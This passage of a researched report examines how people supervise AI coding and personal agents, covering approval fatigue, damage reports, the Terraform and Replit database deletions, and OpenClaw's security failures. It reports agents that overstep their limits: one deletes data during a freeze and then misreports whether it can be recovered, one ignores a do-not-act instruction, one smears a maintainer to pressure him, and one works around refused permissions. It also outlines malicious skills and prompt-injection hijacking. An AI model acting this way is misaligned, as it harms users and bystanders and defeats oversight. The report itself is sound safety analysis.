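Experienced users may instead have stopped checking. Rising interruptions are only weak evidence against this. Once someone has turned off the prompts, interrupting is the only way left to stop an action in progress, so even a fairly inattentive user might do it more than before. The count also treats all interruptions alike, whether the user is adding a requirement or saving a database. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a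 correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Other users had got enough help to carry on alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%).

Experienced users also interrupt rarely compared with how much the agent does. A rate of 9% is about one turn in eleven. In its later study of expertise, Anthropic found that each prompt set off about ten actions on average, so an experienced user may interrupt about once in 110 actions. This figure is rough because the two studies used different samples. It also leaves out people who review the changes afterwards, which works well for code edits but is too late to prevent a deletion or a leaked password.

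The published figures are averages for everyone at a given level of experience, so they don't show whether the people who auto-approve are also the ones who interrupt. Most of the interruptions could come from experienced users who still approve actions by hand, while those on auto-approve rarely check what the agent is doing. It is equally possible that users on auto-approve do most of the interrupting.

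Some of the rise in auto-approve may have nothing to do with trust. Auto-approve was off by default, so people who would have wanted it from the first day still had to discover the setting, and in the data they look like people who grew more trusting. Anthropic acknowledges this. It has since changed the default on most of its plans to an automated check that replaces most prompts, so nobody can repeat the study under the same conditions.

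The most experienced users in the study were unusual. The oldest accounts it covered were five months old when Anthropic published it, so reaching 750 sessions meant averaging about five a day with no days off. These users are much closer to enthusiast power users than to the typical professional with a year's practice. They are also the ones who did not quit. Auto-approve may help people get through more sessions, which would make it partly a cause of their experience as well as a result. Following the same people from their first session would help separate these explanations, but Anthropic reported averages by account experience.

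Anthropic itself raises the possibility that experienced users interrupt more often because they take on harder tasks, which need more human input whoever is supervising. More interruptions therefore don't necessarily mean more vigilance.

These findings come from one company's data about one product, used overwhelmingly for software. Code is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it and compare versions before releasing it, so the results may not carry over to law, finance or the personal agents that hobbyists run at home. Anthropic also studied its API, through which other companies build on its models, and found some apparent human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. That fits the idea that people check less as they delegate more, but Anthropic can't tell how experienced those users are, and it regards both figures as upper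 bounds. The company also has a commercial interest in the question, because it sells agents that are more useful when they run for longer. It used the study to argue against rules that would require a human to approve every action.

The study's most serious gap is that it counted approvals and interruptions but didn't compare how often beginners and experienced users suffered harm, such as lost files. The nearest substitute is Anthropic's expertise study, in which a prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions and a prompt from a novice about five. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. So experts delegate more per instruction and are also better at recovering from problems. But that study rated skill at the task, not time spent with the product, and a session can succeed while doing damage, for example if the agent passes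 every test but copies a password somewhere public.

Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Stepping in less often can therefore go with better results. On balance, experienced users seem to have changed how they supervise agents rather than stopped supervising them. It is unclear whether they now catch as many mistakes as before, and they may not have caught many then.

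### What it means to approve 93% of prompts

A person who has to click "approve" dozens of times an hour may stop reading what they approve, a problem developers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as a known problem with Claude Code and reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts.

Careful and careless users could both approve 93% of prompts, so that number should not be read as an error rate. Suppose an agent shows 1,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous. A careful user who rejects those 10, plus 60 harmless but unwanted ones, approves 93%. So does a careless user who approves all 10 dangerous prompts and rejects 70 harmless ones for trivial reasons. If nearly all requests are safe, even a perfect supervisor will approve nearly all of them. The figure also excludes users who have turned prompts off and commands that users have told the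 agent not to ask about again.

The approval rate has since risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which could mean that users pay less attention or that agents ask for fewer unwanted things. But users reject 39% of the plans that agents present for approval. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that people approve individual commands by reflex. It is some evidence of that, but people often reject a plan because they want to improve it, and a routine command rarely needs improving.

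Researchers can measure real errors only if they know in advance which prompt is dangerous. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

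This is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the 93%, and it suggests that prompts were a weak safeguard to begin with. The testers probably did worse than real users would, because they were not working on their own projects, had nothing to lose, and may have assumed that a study would not let them destroy anything. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic published the result to support the automated check that it was about to make the default. The result describes fatigue within a single session, so it doesn't show whether people get worse over months of use.

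An experiment from outside Anthropic also supports this. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. In most cases where the agent went too far, a human had explicitly approved the action.

By the summer of 2026, working without permission prompts had spread beyond a few enthusiasts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The share of sessions that bypass checks may differ from the share of users who do so, but if Rogers's threshold for an unstoppable innovation applies here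 at all, developers have probably missed the chance to talk users out of the habit.

### What practitioners say they do

Usage data doesn't show why someone clicked. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the answers to design a survey. Of the 115 respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of those 107 people, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think that figure is probably too low, because people tend to present themselves well in surveys. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Others blamed deadlines. One said they had three hours to deliver something, so they let the agent generate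 it, tested that it worked and shipped it without reading it.

People familiar with agents still reported checking some requests more carefully than others. In the survey, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of requests they did not expect. 56% said they would never give an agent full administrator rights. If people really behave this way, they are focusing their attention sensibly, and they could approve most requests while still making quite good decisions about the few that matter. However, the testers who missed most of the dangerous commands give us reason to doubt that people do this as well as they think.

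The respondents supervised agents in several ways, and they could choose more than one answer:

| What respondents said they do | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69% |
| Check the result once the agent has finished | 52% |
| Set limits before it starts | 50% |
| Let it run with little active monitoring | 40% |
| Review changes step by step | 31% |
| Watch which files it reads | 26% |

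The first and fourth rows add up to more than 100%, so some people must do both, probably watching closely on some tasks and not on others. Of all respondents, 70% said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky, and 32% said they paid less once an agent had proved reliable. These answers support Anthropic's view that supervision changes form, but they also show how that change can lead to hardly supervising at all, as with one interviewee who would cross their fingers and "hope it does the right thing".

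One interviewee, who was debugging with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, refused several of its permission requests. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, apparently by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still within the limits. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. Reading every prompt would not have been enough to prevent this, because the access already granted allowed those changes.

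The researchers recruited respondents through professional contacts, social media and online forums about AI agents, which favours people with strong views or bad experiences. They also collected too little background information to compare respondents by seniority or product. Although a third of respondents believe they have become less careful, the study therefore can't show whether the heaviest users are less careful than anyone else.

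### 290 reports of damage

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub, where programmers report faults to a product's developers. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the whole set, and then reviewed its labels.

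Of the 290 reports, 158 described incidents with confirmed harm. The other 132, almost half, described things that could go wrong. Of these, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 pointed out a weakness without showing that it had caused harm.

Auto-approve was a contributing cause in 80 reports. In 31 reports, some of which also involved auto-approve, the user saw a prompt but it gave them too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The model's mistakes contributed to more reports (168), as did weaknesses in the software that carries out its actions (218). One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. A vigilant user might have caught this, but only by noticing that a character was missing.

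Some users had removed a safeguard because it got in their way. One person turned off Cursor's delete protection so the coding agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern with sandboxes, which often blocked legitimate work. Repeated requests to rerun a command outside the sandbox led people to disable it altogether. These cases make it hard to divide the blame neatly between reckless users and poor products.

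The damage was permanent in 40% of the incidents and attacks whose outcome the researchers could establish, with a total loss of data in 23% and a partial loss in 17%. Recovery was easy in 31% and took substantial effort in 29%. In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on.

Users who let an agent run and step in when something looks wrong may step in too late. In 68% of the reported cases where the agent's response is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, so users could not rely on it to alert them. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this is known, but by then it had already happened. The true share of people who notice is probably lower, since someone who never discovers that a file is missing has nothing to report.

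Public reports can't be used to calculate an accident rate, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without an accident. Most people who lose a file probably tell no one, so dividing the 158 incidents by the millions of people who use coding agents would understate the rate. People are also more likely to post about dramatic losses than minor ones, which would inflate the 40%. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, but that difference may reflect how many people use each product and where they complain.

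The figure for auto-approve has the same problem. Its 80 reports are 28% of the total, which would be alarming if only 5% of sessions ran on auto-approve but reassuring if half did. Anthropic later reported a figure of 25% for Claude Code sessions. The similar percentages don't show that auto-approve adds no risk, because Anthropic's figure covers a single product in a later period and the 28% includes reports of mere weaknesses. Zhong and colleagues did not compare accident rates per session with and without auto-approve, or sort users by experience.

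People who know coding agents well still have accidents with them. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents exceeded their instructions, and its engineers have described some that involved the company's own staff. One agent deleted branches of code from a shared server after a user asked it to "clean up old branches". Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted changes to a live database. The log doesn't show whether staff had more accidents per session than outsiders.

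### How a Terraform teacher lost a database

The deletion of Alexey Grigorev's database shows how an expert can supervise a coding agent well and then fail to an hour later. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose free courses have attracted more than 100,000 sign-ups. He published a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* and gave more detail in Rootly's interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. The two accounts agree on the main events, but both are his own.

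Grigorev was using Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to a written description and records what it has built in a state file. He teaches Terraform and knew his system so well that he felt he could change it half asleep. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he wanted to add a new website to the setup that already ran his course platform. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

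Grigorev had recently changed laptops, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and prepared to build everything again. Grigorev expected five or six new items and saw about a hundred. The agent was running without permission checks, so it had begun to create them while he was still working out what was wrong. He interrupted it and asked why. Anthropic describes this kind of intervention among experienced users, and so far it had prevented any serious damage.

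He told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. In the interview he recalls warning it not to touch the live system and asking to see a list first. While it worked, he fetched an archive containing the old state file. He pointed the agent to it, thinking the deletions had finished. He did not notice the agent unpack the archive into its working folder. The state file there now described the real course platform instead of the duplicates.

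The agent next proposed running Terraform's "destroy" command as a cleaner option than removing items individually. Grigorev thought this made sense and let the agent proceed. At about 11 p.m., the command deleted the live platform's database, network and servers, along with two and a half years of students' homework and projects. The automatic backups were deleted too, because the cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), deletes them along with the database. Grigorev found out when the website would not load.

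The students, who had not agreed to any of this, lost access to the platform for about a day, and some were in the final modules of a course that was still running. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support to get a quick response. AWS found a copy of the data that he could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Without that copy, he wrote, the records of older courses would have been permanently lost.

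Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but Grigorev had several later chances to stop it. Permission prompts would probably have helped with the first mistake, since Terraform would have waited while he puzzled over the hundred items. They might also have drawn his attention to the unpacking of the archive. But a prompt for the "destroy" command would probably have made no difference, because he was watching the agent and had already seen and agreed to the command, with a mistaken idea of what it would delete.

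Grigorev blames himself, not the agent. He wrote that he had relied on it too much and had removed "the last safety layer" by delegating commands he should have run himself. Since the accident, he reviews every Terraform plan, runs anything destructive himself, and keeps backups that Terraform can't delete. He still uses coding agents, which save him a lot of time, and he told Rootly that he is probably still overconfident about Terraform.

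### Jason Lemkin and Replit

A more famous deletion involved a heavy user with much less technical knowledge. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software community SaaStr, spent more than 100 hours building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit, posting about the project on X as he went. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he called the process "addictive" before things went badly wrong on the eighth day.

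Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies. It then wrote, incorrectly, that he could not restore an earlier version. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described how to roll back a project, including its database. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although the project was only days old. Many retellings dwell on such messages, but a model generated them when asked to explain itself, and at least two of its statements were wrong.

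Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself. He later said he should have challenged the agent's claim that the data was gone. So the lasting loss was small, and checking an independent source would have spared him a lot of alarm.

Lemkin had told the agent clearly and repeatedly to make no changes, and he had not approved a dangerous request. But Replit gave him no way to enforce his instruction, and its agent had direct access to the live data. He had assumed that the test and live versions of his app used separate databases, but they shared one. A professional developer would have been more likely to check, but a product aimed at people who can't program should not depend on its users checking. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the company would separate the two databases automatically.

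Experienced people still give agents access to live systems. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its database and backups in nine seconds to a single command from a Cursor agent, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Someone relying on interrupting the agent would have had to read the command, understand it and stop it within that time.

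## What happened when hobbyists ran OpenClaw agents at home?

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that works as a personal assistant and runs on a computer its user controls. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. The user connects it to a model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, then sends it instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat app. It can run commands, change files, and use any email, calendar or other account the user gives it access to. It can also extend itself by installing add-ons called skills or modifying its own code (*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, 2026).

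Steinberger first called OpenClaw "Clawdbot". Anthropic thought the name was too close to Claude, so he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later.

OpenClaw's best-known forerunner, AutoGPT, came out in March 2023. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to split a goal into steps and attempt them one by one. It became very popular on GitHub within weeks, but it often got stuck in loops and seldom finished anything substantial.

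### The rush of January and February 2026

OpenClaw had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub by the end of January and 360,000 by May. Starring a project is more like bookmarking it than installing it, so nobody knows how many people ran the agent. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes the early fans as a particular set of Silicon Valley AI boosters, who liked that the agent took the initiative and that they could text it.

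Many hobbyists posted about their setups, and some bought a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, just to run the agent. Steinberger asked people to sponsor the project's contributors instead of buying Mac minis. *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026), a blog post that collects hobbyists' reactions, quotes one owner, Aaron Ng, who gave the agent its own Apple, Gmail and GitHub accounts and no access to his. Others reported taking the same sensible precaution. But a commenter asked how useful the agent could be in isolation, since connecting it to everything was "the whole point".

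He also warned that most non-technical people should not install it. Cruz's analysis for the security company Bitsight, *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reproduces that advice and the installer's blunt warnings. Cruz thinks most users clicked through the warnings because they wanted the latest tool.

The rush soon spread beyond California. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) cites reports of mass installation events outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, and of Chinese local governments subsidising companies that built on OpenClaw. By then the users included not only enthusiasts but also many people who were following a craze or doing their jobs.

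### How many were reachable from the internet?

Within days of the rush, security companies found OpenClaw control panels on the open internet. Anyone who got into one could control its agent. Published counts of exposed panels for January and February range from about 900 to more than 135,000.

Several companies ran their own scans. Censys published its results in *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Hunt.io in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), and SecurityScorecard in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. The highest February figure came from SecurityScorecard's live dashboard, according to Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026). An "instance" in these counts is one running copy of the software.

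| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Control panels with "Clawdbot" or "Moltbot" in the page title | 21,639 |
| *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | Published 3 February | Control panels with any of the three names in the title | 17,470 |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | All distinct instances seen in daily scans of the default port | Over 30,000 |
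| SecurityScorecard | About 9 February | Instances found in the first 24 hours of scanning | Over 40,000 |
| Constantinescu | Published 12 February | SecurityScorecard's running total | Over 135,000 |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | Instances in Censys data that had answered a scan since 30 March | 63,070 |

Some of the spread between counts reflects real growth. According to AI CERTs, two counts on 25 January came to about 900 and 1,009. Censys recorded a rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week, so scans taken a few days apart can give very different counts.

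The counting methods also differ. Bitsight's 30,000 counts every instance it saw over 13 days, including experiments that lasted an afternoon, so fewer were online at any one time. But Bitsight checked only OpenClaw's default port (a numbered channel for network connections). Hunt.io found just 47% of its instances there, which suggests that Bitsight missed many. A computer can also run several instances. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives SecurityScorecard's early total as 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses.

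The count jumped to 135,000 on the same day that news outlets were reporting 40,000. SecurityScorecard's figure of 40,000 covered only the first 24 hours of its scan, so most of those instances seem likely to have been running already, with the scan still finding them. Constantinescu took the jump as a sign of alarming growth.

One early count of exposed OpenClaw instances is probably a mistake. VentureBeat reported that researchers had found "over 1,800 exposed instances" leaking passwords and chat histories, but didn't name the scan. The figure probably comes from Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen*, which reported that the security company Knostic had found 1,862 exposed MCP servers. MCP is a standard way to connect AI models to tools, and many products other than OpenClaw use it. Anvilogic's *No Auth, No Control* covered the scan in August 2025, three months before Clawdbot's release. In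 January 2026 VentureBeat put Knostic's number next to a warning about Clawdbot, and AI CERTs later presented it as a count of Clawdbot dashboards.

Much larger numbers circulated in March. In a VentureBeat interview reposted by Claw Times, Etay Maor of Cato Networks ran a live Censys search and found almost 500,000 instances, up from 230,000 a week earlier. CyberDesserts also used Censys that month and found 63,070. It published its search, which counted only recent responses on four ports, and only those Censys had identified as OpenClaw. Maor's search was presumably looser. The smaller number is easier to trust because other people can repeat the search.

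Tens of thousands of instances were probably reachable on a typical day in early February, though most were likely not in anyone's home. In a sample of 2,500 addresses, Hunt.io found that 98.6% belonged to cloud or hosting companies, where a hobbyist can rent a small server for about $5 a month. Home routers normally block incoming connections, so these scans provide very little information about agents running on home computers.

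### How many were vulnerable?

Most of the reachable instances that Censys found still required a token, a kind of password, before anyone could use them. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, one of the first to warn about the problem, found hundreds of control panels with a simple search. Among those he examined by hand, eight had no password and let any visitor run commands. He found keys to paid AI services in some of the exposed instances and months of private conversations in two.

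SecurityScorecard made the main attempt to count vulnerable instances. It first flagged 12,812 of its 40,214 instances (32%) as open to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the machine. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* reports an update, with 15,200 vulnerable instances and 42,900 addresses, which gives the 35.4% in SecurityScorecard's own post. Infosecurity Magazine says that 63% were vulnerable, but this fits neither set of totals. Hunt.io called all 17,470 of its instances vulnerable, but it had found them by page title, which does not show whether the owner had installed the fix.

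The best available estimate is about a third, and it comes from one company. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026), a third-party check of the company's report against OpenClaw's code, notes that by the time the report came out, the project had fixed all three flaws it cited. Owners who had updated were safe from those flaws, but 78% of the exposed instances still carried one of the project's two earlier names, which suggests that most owners had not updated.

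The counts also leave out people whose agents were vulnerable but not visible from the public internet. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw that let a malicious web page steal the user's token and take over the agent. The attack worked even if the agent accepted connections only from its own computer, because the user's browser made the connection. Someone who had kept their Mac mini off the public internet could still lose control of it by opening a malicious link.

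### Malicious skills

OpenClaw users share skills through a public marketplace called ClawHub. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, for a task such as posting on social media. The agent follows these instructions with all the access its owner has given it, so installing a stranger's skill is much like running a stranger's program.

O'Reilly showed how easily this could go wrong by uploading a harmless skill called "What Would Elon Do", which displayed a message telling users that he could have hacked them. Because people took a high download count as a sign of safety, he also wrote a script that raised the skill's counter by 4,000. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks, describes the skill as "achieving 4,000+ downloads within a single hour". According to O'Reilly's account to 404 Media, most of those downloads were fake, so the figure doesn't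 measure how many people were fooled.

Criminals had the same idea. The security company Koi audited all of the roughly 2,800 skills available at the time and found that about 340 were malicious. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, about 320 of those belonged to a single campaign that installed infostealers, programs that collect passwords and other secrets. Fortune (2026) describes a separate report by OpenSourceMalware, which found 14 skills, uploaded within days, that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools. Many of the harmful instructions that OpenSourceMalware found were in plain text in the first paragraph of the skill's main file, where readers could have noticed them and a basic automated scan by the marketplace could have detected them.

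About one skill in eight was therefore malicious. Neither audit established how many people installed one, and the share of users harmed may have been lower if the popular skills were mostly safe. *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* (Cheek, 2026) reports that attacks began within 72 hours of the agent's wide adoption and lists poisoned skills among the methods.

### Moltbook's open database

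Moltbook, the social network for agents, launched the same week as the rush. Agents posted and commented there, and their owners could watch. Some posts seemed to show agents plotting to hide from humans, and screenshots of those posts spread widely.

The more serious problem was that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database, as the security company Wiz reported in February 2026. The database held about 1.5 million keys that agents used to log in, about 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents. Someone with these keys could have posted as any agent on the site. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours of hearing from Wiz. Wiz showed that outsiders could get in, but not that criminals had done so. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that he relied on AI to build the site and wrote none of its code himself.

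Wiz also found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of almost 90 each, so the number of agents is a poor measure of how many hobbyists took part. A researcher at the security company Tenable who went undercover on the site could not tell real agents from spam bots or from people pretending to be agents. He had little success getting agents to run a command, although some gave away information. A more determined attacker might have done better.

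The owners bore this risk and could have done little about it except stay away, because configuring an agent carefully at home does not protect a key that someone else stores in an open database.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to delete or archive. She told it not to act until she approved, but it began deleting emails anyway. Her posts on X are the main source for this episode.

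Yue messaged the agent from her phone to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to her Mac mini to stop it. She explained that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it filled the agent's working memory. The software then condensed the conversation to make room, and the summary left out her instruction not to act.

Yue called it a rookie mistake and said her successful tests had made her overconfident. She had supervised the agent much as experienced Claude Code users do, by letting it work and stepping in when it went wrong. That approach needs a working stop command, but hers was just another message to the agent. Like Jason Lemkin's code freeze, her limit on the agent was only an instruction in a conversation. If the agent had been given permission to read mail but not delete it, it could not have deleted any, however full its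 memory became.

The loss affected Yue, who had chosen to take the risk, and may also have affected people waiting for her replies. Her case is evidence that a specialist in AI safety can make the same mistake as any other enthusiast.

### The matplotlib blog post

The other well-known case harmed Scott Shambaugh, who had never used OpenClaw. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to the code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project had reserved the task for human newcomers and required a person to take responsibility for any AI contribution.

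The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. It had looked up his past work, and it accused him of being prejudiced against AI and protecting his own position. Shambaugh wrote on his blog that the agent was trying to damage his reputation and pressure him into accepting the code. The agent later posted an apology.

The agent's owner eventually came forward anonymously, called the project a social experiment and denied ordering or reviewing the attack. The owner also shared the file that set the agent's personality, which included instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down. If this account is true, the agent attacked Shambaugh without anyone deciding that it should, after its owner had made it combative, let it publish on the open internet and paid little attention to it. Outsiders can't check how much the owner directed the agent, and the owner has an obvious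 reason to blame the software.

Either way, Shambaugh had to defend himself in public and had no quick way to find out who was responsible. In most of the accidents with coding agents, by contrast, the victim could at least name the person whose agent had caused the damage.

### Defaults, choices and attackers

An ordinary OpenClaw installation accepted connections only from the same computer, as Censys says. The version packaged for Docker, a popular tool for running software in containers, accepted them from the wider network. Many accounts blame OpenClaw's defaults for the exposed control panels. SecurityScorecard reported that the software accepted connections from any network "out of the box", which the third-party check found misleading. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents with OpenClaw as its case study, traces the exposure to Docker misconfiguration, cloud hosting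 and deliberate choices by users.

In Cruz's account, users typically wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they rented a server and changed the setting that limited it to local connections, often on the advice of online influencers. OpenClaw then blocked the connection and displayed an explanation. Some users got round the block by turning on an option with "allow insecure" in its name. Others put another program in front of the agent, which made visitors from the internet look like local users.

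The project still deserves part of the blame. Early versions could run with no password, and later ones required one but accepted the single letter "a". O'Reilly got in partly because the software trusted any connection that seemed to come from its own machine. Developers can expect some customers to look for the easiest way around a security requirement, and OpenClaw made its own far too easy to avoid.

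*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) gives a rough idea of which weaknesses people reported. It identifies 521 weaknesses in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues. Poor access control made up 35%, exposure of data or interfaces 18%, and injection 17%. Injection includes prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material such as an email divert an agent from its user's task. The counts don't show which weaknesses led to losses.

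The causes often worked together, but the harms differ in what would have prevented them and in who suffered:

| Main cause | Example | Who bore the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure design or defaults | A web page could take over an agent that its owner had kept off the public internet | Owners, including careful ones |
| The user's choices | Opening the control panel to the internet with a weak password | The owner, and anyone whose messages or files the agent could reach |
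| The user's choices | Letting a combative agent publish without review | An outsider, Shambaugh |
| Attackers | Skills that stole passwords | Owners who installed them, and possibly their employers |
| Another company's mistake | Moltbook's open database | Owners who had signed up their agents |

The incident with Yue's inbox is hard to place in this table because the software lost her instruction, which is a design fault, but she had also given it the power to delete her mail.

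Running OpenClaw could also expose people who had not installed it, such as those who had private conversations with its users. Employers were at risk too. Bitsight found instances in networks belonging to healthcare, finance and government organisations, and Cruz warns that even an agent on a home computer can expose an employer once its owner connects a work mailbox. How often this led to real losses is unknown, because the scans found exposed instances but did not record whether anyone had broken into them.

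Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* argues that these dangers are inherent in agents generally, and that OpenClaw amplifies them with its memory, broad permissions and user-controlled settings. That seems right. OpenClaw's enthusiasts ran into the problems early because their agents had all three at once.

### How the project and others responded

O'Reilly told 404 Media that Steinberger took reports seriously, began pushing fixes immediately and showed "no ego about it". The project fixed the web page flaw shortly before its public disclosure on 3 February and removed the option to run without a password. It also began scanning the skills on ClawHub for malware.

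The attention brought in many bug reports. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit, another 150 followed in the last 12 days of February, and 247 more arrived by mid-April. The total is high for one program mostly because so many people had started looking. This free testing was probably the greatest benefit of OpenClaw's popularity. But a fix only helps people who install it, and the project had no way to update other people's machines or shut them down.

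The model companies had concerns besides security. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, while OpenClaw remained open source. In April, Anthropic stopped letting customers run OpenClaw on flat-rate Claude subscriptions, saying that such heavy use strained its capacity, but customers could still pay by usage. The change made running an agent all day more expensive but no safer, and users could switch to another company's model or run an open-weight one where no company could see what the agent did.

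Some employers banned OpenClaw from work devices. Wired reported in February that an executive at Meta had told staff to keep it off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. CyberDesserts reported that on 11 March the Chinese authorities barred state-run enterprises and government agencies from installing it on office devices and told bank employees to declare any copies they already had. Such bans protect the office network, but they can't stop an employee from connecting a work account to an agent at home.

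CyberDesserts argues that the warnings worked, because the number of exposed instances fell by 53% between SecurityScorecard's peak in February and the end of March. This evidence is weak because it compares SecurityScorecard's running total with a fresh scan of another company's data. Maor's searches in March also pointed to rapid growth. CyberDesserts is more convincing when it says that hiding a control panel does not change what the agent is allowed to do.

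### OpenClaw's security in late 2026

ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises a review of the code by the security firm Trail of Bits. OpenAI supported the review through a programme called Patch the Planet. The auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, and the project fixed all those it could act on. One recurring fault was that permissions did not carry over correctly when an agent worked through several steps. Another was that an agent already working on a task could keep using access after its owner had withdrawn it.

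New problems keep appearing. In June, Fadilpašić's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (2026) reported that the marketplace still contained malware, including two infostealers for Macs. In September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed another high-severity flaw, in OpenClaw's connection to the workplace chat service Slack. Tools that add protection can also have flaws. In March, the chipmaker Nvidia announced NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox with tighter controls. In August, Waqas's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* (2026) described a way for a website to plant lasting instructions in agents that used NemoClaw.

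OpenClaw's defaults remain its weakest point. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, made installation easier and postponed the more complex settings. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), the release also added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, and it stores passwords and other secrets unencrypted. The newcomers attracted by the easier installation are the least likely to find the sandbox and turn it on. Companies are also still struggling to contain the agent. In November, Perry called it a major security challenge in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (2026).

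## Who shares jailbreaks, and why?

Sharing jailbreaks became a public pastime as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People posted screenshots of forbidden answers on Twitter and Reddit, and readers copied the prompts, altered them and posted their own versions. A careless OpenClaw owner mostly endangers their own accounts, but someone who publishes a jailbreak gives strangers a way to do what a developer tried to prevent, and can't control how they use it.

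### What early jailbreakers said about themselves

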